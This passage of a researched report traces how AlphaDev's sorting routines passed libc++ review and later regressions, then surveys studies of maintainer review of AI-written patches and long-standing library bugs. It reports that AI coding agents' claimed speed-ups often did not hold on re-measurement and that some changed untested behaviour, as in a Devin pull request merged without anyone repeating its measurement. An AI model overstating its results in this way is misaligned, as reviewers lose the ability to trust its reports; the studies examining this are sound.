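Klauser then asked where the speed came from. AlphaDev had produced assembly, but Gelmi's patch was in C++, and a compiler can turn a C++ conditional expression into either a jump or a conditional move. Klauser guessed that the patch relied on getting conditional moves, and Gelmi confirmed it. Klauser later looked for a way to force clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, to produce them and found none. Louis Dionne, the libc++ maintainer with the final say, suggested the function names the patch ended up using, such as `__sort3_maybe_branchless`. The "maybe" is accurate because users run the instructions the compiler generates from the C++,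 not AlphaDev's sequence.

Klauser also noticed poor benchmark results for lists of four elements. Gelmi replied that the results on random data were very good, and that the poor ones came from tests that repeatedly sorted the same arrangement. The processor could then predict every jump, so jumping did not slow the old code. Klauser accepted this explanation, which is fair, but some real programs sort lists that are already nearly in order, and the old code would have the same advantage there.

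#### Which types of element

The first version applied only to integers. After Klauser asked why, Gelmi extended it to all arithmetic types, which include floating-point numbers, and posted more benchmarks. Klauser then asked about any small type that is cheap to copy, such as an optional integer, which holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi tried it. On Intel Skylake the new code made almost no difference, and on ARM it was slower:

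| Optional integers on ARM, random order | Old code | New code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 elements | 5.33 ns | 5.46 ns | +2.4% |
| 4 elements | 5.39 ns | 6.17 ns | +14.5% |
| 5 elements | 6.47 ns | 7.35 ns | +13.5% |
| 16 elements | 10.2 ns | 10.8 ns | +5.7% |

Gelmi thought that the compiler wasn't generating conditional moves for this type. Without them, the new code makes extra comparisons with no benefit. The patch remained limited to arithmetic types, and Klauser approved it on 2 February, subject to Dionne looking at it.

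#### Copied comparators

A sort takes a comparator, the function that decides which of two elements comes first. A comparator may carry data, so libc++ avoids copying it and has a test that fails if a sort makes copies. On 10 February O'Dwyer (2022), another reviewer in the thread, noticed that two of the new helper functions copied the comparator. He asked for a fix and asked why the test hadn't failed.

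He suspected that the test data had the wrong shape to reach the new code. In fact, the test sorted pointers (memory addresses) and the patch applied only to arithmetic types, so the test had been running the old routines. Gelmi fixed the copying and added tests on integers and on lists of exactly three, four and five elements. The copying error was the most concrete bug anyone found during the review, and a person found it by reading the code after the automated test meant to catch it had passed.

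O'Dwyer was still uneasy about how much the patch changed that test file. He also suggested holding the whole patch until libc++ had `ranges::sort`, a newer form of the sort function, because implementing it might mean revisiting the same code. Klauser replied that he didn't expect to start on that for at least four to six months.

#### Narrowing the patch

The disagreement that shaped the final patch was about expensive comparisons. O'Dwyer distinguished four cases: numbers or pointers, each with a simple comparator or a complicated one that looks up other data. As he understood it, the patch sped up sorting with simple comparators and slowed it down with complicated ones, but was enabled according to element type. It therefore also covered numbers with complicated comparators, and would probably make sorting them slower. Gelmi agreed that sorting with complicated comparators would be slower,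 because the branchless code makes more comparisons on average. But he described his patch as covering numbers and pointers with simple comparators, which was not true at the time.

In March, Dionne was still working through the implications. He asked, in what he called the most naive way possible, whether the optimisation would make the sort slower if someone sorted numbers with a very slow comparator. Gelmi said yes. Dionne suggested using the new routines only for trivial comparators, such as the standard "less than", but worried that this might exclude too many uses.

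He had also found the existing tests for `std::sort` inadequate. On 31 March Gelmi submitted a version that used the branchless routines only for arithmetic types with a few simple comparators. He added tests for lists that aren't stored in one continuous stretch of memory and for elements that aren't numbers. He also made the tests check that the output is a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input because, he wrote, the old ones "only check for std::is_sorted". Those tests would have accepted (4, 4, 4) as a sorted version of (4, 4, 1). This was a surprising gap for one of the most heavily used functions in C++, and the same weak tests would have applied to a human contributor's patch.

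Dionne accepted the patch on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it was more conservative. Klauser merged it on 8 April, 74 days after submission, on behalf of Gelmi, who thought he did not have permission to commit to the repository himself. The commit message, which Gelmi (2022) wrote in January, still described the routines as replacements "for integral types". It omitted the extension to floating-point numbers and the restriction to simple comparators, so the message alone gives the wrong scope.

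### What the reviewers checked themselves

Klauser wrote that he had checked the sorting logic and that it looked good to him, without saying how he had checked it. Nobody in the thread posted a proof, but the routines sort so few elements that exhaustive testing could show whether they are correct.

The reviewers focused mostly on how the code fit with the rest of the library. They examined its names, its behaviour under C++03, its treatment of comparators, its scope, and whether the new functions should become part of the library's binary interface. They could judge all of this from the source, and several of their requests changed the code. Gelmi's patch initially covered integers with any comparator, but because the reviewers kept asking where the method would stop working, the final version covered numbers with a handful of comparators.

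The reviewers relied on Gelmi for every benchmark figure in the thread, including the slower results for optional integers, which he could have left out. Dionne (2022) was reading Gelmi's tables when he wrote in his first review that the benchmarks showed "a fairly consistent improvement for the sizes that we care most about". When Klauser proposed including floating-point numbers, he said that he had looked at the generated code but hadn't run benchmarks. Dionne asked whether the keyword `inline`, which he thought should have no effect on the generated code, made any difference. Gelmi reported that removing it slowed some tests on some processors, and Dionne asked for the numbers and let it stay. Nobody measured how a complicated comparator would affect speed. Gelmi was "pretty certain" that it would be slower, and O'Dwyer thought it would be interesting to find out, but the answer became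 unnecessary once the patch was narrowed.

Taking these figures on trust was reasonable because outsiders could rerun libc++'s own benchmark program, and an exaggerated speed-up would at worst have meant a slower sort that still gave right answers. The benchmarks are less reliable as evidence of speed in production, because they timed short sorts in a tight loop on an otherwise idle machine, with the data already in the processor's fast memory. Kutenin (2024), discussing a later change to the same file, warned that such tests "can lie" for this reason. Google gained 10–15% across its fleet from the first version of a different sorting improvement, branch-free partitioning, which was much less than the small benchmarks had suggested. Nobody has published a comparable fleet-wide figure for AlphaDev's routines.

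### The routines since 2022

The condition that won Dionne's approval was fragile. Gelmi had written it to recognise a simple comparator only when the library passed it by reference (a link to the original object) and not by value (a fresh copy), because in the existing code the comparator "seems to be transformed into a reference". If a later change passed it by value, the condition would fail, and the library would go back to the old routines with their jumps without warning.

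That appears to be what happened. In August 2024, Klauser (2024) proposed a clean-up of the file in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, and his patch shows both the old and new code. libc++ keeps precompiled sorts for the built-in number types, and an ordinary ascending sort of integers calls one of these. In the old code, these sorts passed the comparator by value, so they did not meet Gelmi's condition. If this reading of the code is right, the most common kind of sort in libc++ was not using AlphaDev's routines just before the clean-up, though nobody in the discussion said so. Descending sorts with the standard "greater than" comparator took a different path and still used them.

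It isn't certain when this began. Kutenin wrote in October 2024 that "we missed the regression from the last year by accident", which points to 2023. A plausible cause in LLVM's commit log for the file is a reworking of the library's default comparator dated 6 June 2023, one day before *Nature* published the AlphaDev paper online, but the log doesn't prove the connection. Correctness tests could not have caught the regression, because the old routines also sort correctly. If the paper's estimate of trillions of calls a day was right when the team made it, it was probably too high for at least part of the following period.

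The clean-up replaced Gelmi's condition with one that recognises the comparator however the library passes it. It also removed the separate "maybe branchless" functions, an extra layer that Dionne had objected to in February 2022. Dionne (2024) approved it as a refactoring "without meaningful functionality change", and Klauser merged it on 27 August. But it switched the AlphaDev routines back on for ordinary sorts, along with the branch-free partitioning that nilayvaish had contributed separately. Within three weeks, users were reporting slowdowns.

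Di Bella (2024) reported on 16 September that sorts of 300 elements or fewer had become about 20% slower. Klauser (2024) preferred to fix the code rather than revert it, since the results were still correct and he had been through too many reverts over poorly documented slowdowns. Two days later joanahalili (2024) posted an example and tied the slowdown to this commit. Kornienko (2024) put it at 5% to 25% depending on the platform. He added that sorts of more than 5,000 elements ran 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but that his production code sorted shorter lists, so the improvement did not help him. By 20 September eaeltsin (2024) was asking for a quick revert because the uncertainty was blocking internal releases. Dionne reverted the patch that day.

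These were experienced users with large code bases, and within weeks they noticed a slowdown in their programs that the review had missed. When the optimisations apparently stopped working in 2023, the loss seems to have gone unreported for a year or more.

Dionne (2024) had suggested splitting the patch to find out which part caused the slowdown, which would also have shown how the AlphaDev routines perform in real programs, separately from the partitioning. Instead, on 24 October, Kutenin (2024) asked Klauser to resubmit the patch, because it no longer blocked his team and it "fixes a long time bug". Klauser reapplied it on 30 October, explaining in the commit message that it had seemed to slow down small inputs but had also repaired an earlier slowdown on larger ones, so it was worth having on balance (Klauser, 2024). The large gains above 5,000 elements almost certainly came from the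 partitioning, since AlphaDev's own figures for long lists are below 2%. The slowdown on short lists could have come from either optimisation or from both.

The simplification has stayed in LLVM since then, and the commit log places it in the development cycle for version 20. The two-step three-element routine was still in LLVM's repository in August 2026, unchanged from the 2022 patch except that it now returns whether it moved any elements. The library uses it when the elements are numbers, are stored contiguously in memory and are quick to copy, and when the comparator is equivalent to "less than" or "greater than". For a program like Kornienko's, which sorts mostly short lists, the current code may still be slower than the code it replaced in 2024, and the discussion of that change ended without a measurement that would settle the question.

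## What maintainers' review catches and whether it can keep pace

Few patches get as much attention as libc++'s reviewers gave AlphaDev's sorting routines, and AI tools have since multiplied the number of patches awaiting review. The value of a merge as evidence depends on what reviewers can learn from reading code and how much of it they still read.

### What a reviewer can judge from the code

A reviewer usually works from a diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), the author's description and the results of the project's automated tests. These are enough to follow the logic, check that a function still suits the code that calls it, ask whether the change applies to too many cases or too few, and judge whether somebody else could maintain it. Much of the work goes beyond looking for bugs. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, which explains the Rust programming language's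 new rules on AI contributions, Jynn Nelson (2026) says that a great deal of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea in the first place.

Speed is much harder to judge by reading, because it depends on the compiler, the processor and the data. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises older experiments on the problem. Mytkowicz and colleagues (2009) showed that the order in which a build tool joins the parts of a program can turn a measured speed-up into a slowdown. Selakovic and Pradel (2016) studied 98 optimisations of JavaScript programs and found that 16% slowed the program on at least one engine that runs the language. Effects on a whole system are also easy to miss. Chen and Shang (2017) found that about a fifth of the commits (recorded changes) in Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, introduced at least one significant slowdown, as did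 two-thirds of those in RxJava, a Java library.

Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance fixes that AI coding agents had submitted to public projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or close. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The team re-ran 30 merged fixes, all of which had changed a test. By the study's criterion, 18 delivered the gain they claimed, 3 delivered a smaller gain, and 9 brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, and 30 fixes is a small sample, but a merge was poor evidence of a speed-up.

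One review thread in the data shows how a speed claim can pass review without anyone reporting that they repeated the measurement. The coding agent Devin rewrote a slow function in the scheduling program Cal.com and reported cutting its running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested lowering the time limit in the new performance test from 2 seconds to 1. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened. Even the 1-second limit would let through code fourteen times slower than Devin's figure.

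Maintainers' decisions followed the project's history with the agent more closely than the content of the fix. Acceptance rose from between 31% and 37% to 70% as an agent's track record in the project improved, but it was no higher for fixes that came with tests of any kind. Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and 61% of refusals had no stated reason. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 refused fixes that had reported a measurement, the claim held for 6, compared with 18 of 30 accepted fixes. This comparison can't settle whether maintainers pick out the fixes that work, because the team chose the two groups differently and ran the refused fixes only three times each, mostly on test data that the agents had built.

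### How often maintainers accept patches that pass the tests

METR (2026) measured the gap between passing a project's tests and satisfying its maintainers. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with an automated grader that runs tests on each proposed fix. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these issues, including 265 that had passed the grader. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool).

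The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68% of them. Personal judgement seems to explain much of the disagreement, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

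METR treated the 68% as the practical ceiling and divided the models' scores by it, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

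The mildest reason for refusal was poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Maintainers also refused patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Refusals for not fixing the problem are the study's best evidence that reviewers catch faults that tests miss, because nearly all of these patches had passed tests written for that problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 barely beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on merges, but many of its failures shifted from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

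METR's study probably understates what AI patches could achieve in ordinary use, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. Under that rule, the first version of AlphaDev's sorting patch would have counted as a rejection. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they came from only three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

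The models are also old by now. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since. METR found what it called weak evidence that merge scores were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. The personal blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data and argued that merge rates hadn't risen over the later part of the period. With only five models, neither trend is reliable, and the blog's author acknowledged that nobody had measured newer models with the same care.

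The nearest later result comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, the AI company that makes Devin. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects built the tasks by hand and wrote down the conditions under which they would merge a solution, including correctness, performance and keeping the change within scope. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 13.4% of the hardest subset. That figure isn't comparable with METR's because the tasks are deliberately difficult and are scored against written criteria, whereas METR used live reviewers. Still, it suggests that in mid-2026 the best models often fell short of a maintainer's standard on hard tasks.

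### More patches for the same reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

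| At the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, but an approval without comment probably does little of that.

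He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. The team reasonably takes this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same.

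A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. With fewer people reading the code, fewer may notice. A slow routine or a wrong answer on a rare input can remain in the code for a long time. AlphaDev's routines, for example, apparently dropped out of ordinary libc++ sorts for a year or more without complaint. A developer who finds a fault may also repair it without a revert, and AI tools make repairs easy. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

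The revert rate is also a share of a growing total, so it fell by about a fifth even though reverts per developer grew 1.4 times. The data count reverts without linking them to the changes they undid, so they can't show whether AI-written changes are reverted more often than others. The merge rate is even less informative, because the people and bots deciding what to merge had changed how they decided.

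This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound. Elsewhere, the loss of human review appears mostly where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use got a formal review from another person, the same as before agents were used. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to a median of 40% in projects active throughout the period.

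In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-generated revision without further explanation than a human one, even when both had passed the automated tests. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that in practice most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

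#### From code written to software released

Merged code is still some way from software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product:

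| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work, such as review, that AI output can't replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one can stand in for the other only to a small extent. Suppose, for illustration, that the two count equally. The standard formula for output is then

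Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code that AI produces and H is human work on it. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. If X then grows without limit while H stays at 1, Y never exceeds 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. A company in that position could generate ten or a hundred times as much code and finish at most a quarter more work.

The estimates compare people who chose to use AI with people who hadn't, and review is only one of the human steps between a commit and a release. Many projects also release on a fixed schedule, so extra work can make releases larger without making them more frequent. The study is therefore good evidence that something after the code is written limits output, and more indirect evidence that review is the cause.

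### What projects now require of AI contributions

LLVM adopted a written policy in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) closed the pull request *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The stated reason was a growing number of "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model generates before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the author, are accountable for the contribution, and should be able to answer questions about it. They should also label substantial amounts of generated content.

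The policy's central argument is about reviewers' time. It calls a patch "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, if reviewing it takes more effort than the patch is worth to the project. Maintainers may label such a patch extractive and decline to review it unless its author improves it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and automated review tools that post comments no person has checked. Marco Gelmi's sorting patch would have had little trouble under these rules, since he disclosed where the code came from and spent weeks answering questions about it.

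Some LLVM contributors considered the policy too lenient. In the discussion *LLVM AI tool policy*, one argued that the community had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple text-replacement script, unless it had agreed to them in advance. On this view, AI-generated changes belong in the same category.

Rust's rules are stricter. Five Rust teams adopted them for the project's main repository, which had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson announced the policy in August 2026. Nelson explained that a polished, well-tested pull request used to be a sign that somebody had worked to understand the code, but no longer is. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* therefore tells contributors to find a volunteer reviewer before they write any code with a model. According to Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions*,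 an AI review can't by itself justify approving or rejecting a change. If AI-generated changes make up more than half of merges over six weeks, the project can stop accepting them for a while.

Other projects have different concerns, or fewer of them. The GCC compiler project refuses substantial contributions derived from language model output because of copyright, with exceptions for trivial changes and test cases, as Borisov reports in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*. Taken literally, that rule would exclude a substantial routine from AlphaEvolve, however well tested. The Linux kernel has become more permissive. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays a report that contributors no longer have to declare their use of AI, and that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called a ban "utterly stupid".

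### Automated reviewers and stronger tests

If people can't read everything, software could do some of the reading. The company He and colleagues studied already uses AI reviewers, but its results can't distinguish what they caught from what nobody noticed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI review more directly by giving 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, to three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each at three levels of effort. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of every label. The models could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the scoring tests or the official fix.

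Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the AI reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). The best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches, compared with 67% at low effort. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average.

Such a reviewer is too unreliable to decide alone which patches to merge, but it may be useful for screening out wrong ones. The team found that stronger tests reject about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. If a reviewer lets through 45% of the wrong patches and 91% of the correct ones, the wrong share among accepted patches falls from 17% to about 9%. That is a large improvement for a few cents, but roughly one in eleven patches merged on the AI's approval alone would still be wrong.

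These figures could be too high or too low. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may check behaviour that the reported issue doesn't require, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. Without those 32, the data no longer support the finding that more effort catches more wrong patches. Models may also remember the official fix from their training. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI review every change, but they published their data and their results don't make AI review look good.

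The stronger tests in this experiment come from SWE-ABS, which generates extra tests for SWE-bench's issues, partly with a language model. Its developers report that the extra tests reject about 20% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents. That is a considerable gain from automation, but the tests derive from the official fix, which a maintainer looking at a new bug doesn't have. The developers also had to inspect all 500 issues by hand and repair tests for 53 of them because the tests fitted one fix too closely.

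A faster replacement for a correct algorithm is easier to check, because it can be compared with the old code, as in Google's work on FlashAttention. Such a comparison could probably have found some of the 14 behaviour changes that Qi and colleagues detected in merged fixes. A program can also time both versions on several kinds of processor, which reviewers rarely do. These checks help little with a heuristic like Borg's scheduling rule, which is meant to make different choices from the old one.

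For some changes, an automatic proof can replace the tests altogether. LLVM's policy gives an example of a welcome pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. The policy calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". A maintainer with such a proof can skip looking for mistakes and spend the time on whether the project wants the change and who will look after it.

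## What years of wide use show about correctness

Developers test and review a change before merging it. Afterwards, the code runs on inputs that neither its author nor its reviewers chose, in programs they have never seen. People who trust a library routine because it has been around for years reason that if it were wrong, some program would have failed by now and somebody would have traced the failure to the library. AlphaDev's sorting routines seem an ideal case for this reasoning, given the estimate that programs call them trillions of times a day.

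### How much error-free use can rule out

If a routine gives a wrong result on a fraction p of its calls, the chance that N calls, drawn independently from the same mix of inputs, all succeed is (1 − p)^N. This chance is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/N. A trillion successful calls are therefore good evidence that fewer than about three in a trillion go wrong.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If people notice and trace only a fraction q of the failures, the absence of reports implies only that p is at most about 3/(qN). For example, if one wrong answer in a million leads to a bug report against the library, a trillion calls without a report are compatible with three million wrong answers.

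The fraction q depends on the kind of fault. A crash stops the program and usually leaves a record of where it happened. A sort that leaves two neighbouring elements in the wrong order may do no visible harm, or it may cause an odd result much later in another program. The developer of that program will probably suspect their own code first.

The number of calls can also mislead. A deterministic routine gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a program that sorts an unchanged table every night for ten years has tested the sort only once. The calls also reflect what people do with the routine today, so they are weak evidence about inputs that nobody has needed yet and no evidence about inputs that an attacker constructs. The years since AlphaDev's routines were merged overstate their use, because ordinary libc++ sorts apparently stopped using them for a year or more.

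### Three faults that survived for years

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. The version Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library contained a fault for about nine years before it broke a user's program (Bloch, 2006, *Extra, Extra*). The code calculated the middle position as (low + high) / 2. Java's standard integers go up to 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, the computed sum is −1,794,967,296 instead of 2.5 billion. Half of that is not a valid position, so the program stops with an error.

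The fault appears only when a search reaches the far end of a list of more than about a billion elements. About half of the lengths a Java array can have are above that threshold, but for years hardly anyone had an array that long. People found the fault through use as their data grew, partly because Java reports an invalid position as an error. In C, the same mistake has unpredictable results.

The binary search in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same fault, which went unnoticed for two decades even though Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. His proof assumed that the line computed the average of two numbers, which is true in ordinary arithmetic but not for large numbers on a computer. Bloch's repair for C and C++ was also faulty, because those languages leave the result undefined when the sum of two signed integers is too large. He corrected it in 2008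 after a reader pointed out the error.

#### TimSort

Tim Peters designed TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use it. TimSort divides a list into runs, stretches already in order, and keeps a stack of the lengths of the runs it has yet to merge. It is designed to keep each run on the stack longer than the next two together. If that rule holds, the lengths grow so quickly that even a huge list needs only a few dozen entries. Java's version therefore reserved a fixed number of entries, 40 for the longest lists.

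The code checked the rule only for the three most recent runs. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which runs of length 28, 20, 6 and 4 are waiting and a run of 8 arrives. Since 6 is less than 4 + 8, TimSort merges the 6 and the 4, which leaves 28, 20, 10 and 8. Merging then stops because the last three satisfy the rule, with 20 greater than 10 + 8. But 28 is less than 20 + 10, so the rule no longer holds further down the stack. The same thing can happen with the longer runs found in practice. With enough violations, the stack outgrows its reserved space and the Java program crashes.

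De Gouw and de Boer's group found the fault while trying to prove TimSort correct with KeY, a tool for constructing and checking proofs about Java programs. They began in 2013 and reported the bug in February 2015, about 13 years after Peters designed the algorithm. Once they had written the rule down formally, it took them an afternoon to see that the code didn't maintain it. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the cause, because a Java program with the 40-entry limit crashed only on lists of more than 67 million elements with a very unusual pattern of runs. There had been one warning, an earlier bug report that Java's developers addressed by raising the limit for shorter lists from 19 entries to 24. This removed the symptom but not the cause.

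Python's developers adopted the group's repair, which checks the last four runs. Java's developers kept the old merging code and increased the stack to 49 entries. They relied on the group's claim that the rule could never fail for two neighbouring runs, which was supported only by a hand-written proof. The claim was false, and Auger and colleagues constructed a list that needed 50 entries and crashed Java's sort again. They count "three consecutive mistakes" about the size of this stack.

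The machine-checked proof covered the version with four checks but was incomplete, because KeY ran out of memory on the two long methods that do the merging. It rules out this crash but does not establish that TimSort always returns a correctly sorted list.

#### The slow case in libc++

The third fault could make libc++'s sort slow, but it never made the output wrong. Since 2011, the C++ standard has required sorting n elements to take at most on the order of n log n comparisons, even in the worst case; before then, the limit applied only to the average. After the change, libc++ still used a form of quicksort that could take on the order of n² comparisons if it repeatedly chose bad pivots.

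In September 2014, Orson Peters filed *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log N)* in LLVM's bug tracker. He used a published method that builds a worst-case input by choosing the results of comparisons while the sort runs, so that every pivot is a bad one. For 6,400 elements, libc++ made 5,264,298 comparisons, while the GNU compiler's standard library made 244,850. Doubling the length from 3,200 multiplied libc++'s count by 3.7 and GNU's by 2.2.

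Peters attached a patch that made the sort switch to heapsort if it had split a list too many times. Heapsort is usually slower but has no quadratic worst case. In March 2015, a maintainer wrote that he was waiting for benchmarks to check that the patch wouldn't slow anything down. Kumar and Shanmughan (2017) presented a similar fix to LLVM developers in *Optimizing std::sort in libc++*, but the project did not close the bug until November 2021, more than seven years after the report.

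*Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) gives a likely reason for the delay. After the repair, one in several thousand sorts at Google switched to heapsort, and the engineers found no statistically significant improvement in speed. The fault had barely slowed sorting for ordinary users, so they had little reason to press for a repair. It mattered more to anyone who sorted data from strangers, since an attacker could choose data that made the sort very slow.

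All three faults appeared only on inputs that were rare in ordinary use. These cases don't show how common such faults are, because we know only about the ones someone found. Many old library routines may be correct.

### What Google found in the code around its sort

Google's programs had been using libc++'s sort for years when its engineers prepared to replace it with a faster one. Kutenin reports that the project found several hundred bugs, some of them critical. Most of his examples are in the code that called the sort.

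Many programs depended on how the old sort ordered equal elements. For example, if a program sorts the pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2) by their first number only, either pair may come first. The engineers found these programs by shuffling every list before sorting it in test builds. Shuffling doesn't affect a program that uses the sort properly, so a test that fails after shuffling usually depends on an order the sort doesn't guarantee. They took the random seed from the program's address in memory, so the order stayed the same within one run but could change in the next. LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization*, the design document for this feature, reports that a couple of thousand of Google's tests depended on such details.

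Some of these dependencies could cause failures outside the tests. If two services compress the same data with an algorithm that sorts internally, and only one of them has the new sort, their checksums may not match. Kutenin warns that this could cause errors for users and even data loss. In a couple of places, the engineers had to keep the old sort available while teams changed their code. Other teams switched to C++'s stable sort, which keeps equal elements in their original order but was 10–15% slower in Google's benchmarks.

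Other callers had bugs that the old code had often hidden. The C++ function `nth_element` puts the correct element at one chosen position and leaves the others in no particular order. To find the median of a list with an even number of elements, some programs called it twice, once for each middle position, and read both values only after the second call. That call could move the first value, but the old implementation often happened to leave it in place. Kutenin found more examples of this mistake in a ten-minute search of public code.

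#### Comparators that break the rules

Invalid comparators also caused trouble. A comparator must never place an element before itself, or place both a before b and b before a. A comparator that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" breaks both rules when two elements are equal.

At the time, libc++ used insertion sort for up to 30 simple elements, and a faulty comparator usually did no harm there. It used quicksort for longer lists. One quicksort loop moves along the list until the comparator returns false, and relies on this happening when it reaches an element equal to the pivot. If the comparator returns true for equal elements, the loop can run past the end of the list. A program could therefore pass every test with 30 elements and crash with 31. According to a test file in LLVM, `std::sort` has read outside its list in such cases, while the stable sort does not.

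Checking every comparator rule for every group of three elements would take far longer than sorting, so Google's engineers checked a sample of up to 20 elements per call. In 2023, invalid comparators were still causing an outage at Google every few months.

Java's standard library contained an invalid comparator. *Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022* (2022) describes a short program that repeatedly shuffles and sorts a list of dates. In Java 8, it stops with an error because the comparison method breaks its contract. The library's `Date` class counts milliseconds, while its subclass `Timestamp` stores nanoseconds separately, so comparing the two could give inconsistent answers. A later version of Java fixed the comparison, and the program then ran without error.

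Years of use in Google's programs had tested the old sort only in combination with the code that called it. A correct replacement could still make those programs fail, so a failure after a rollout doesn't prove that the new algorithm is wrong. Likewise, the old sort's good record did not carry over to the new one.

AlphaDev's routines avoided most of these problems because LLVM's reviewers had limited them to numbers with simple comparators. Equal integers are identical, so their order doesn't matter. The one exception among floating-point numbers is zero, because positive and negative zero compare as equal but are stored differently, and dividing by them gives different results.

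### Testing every possible order

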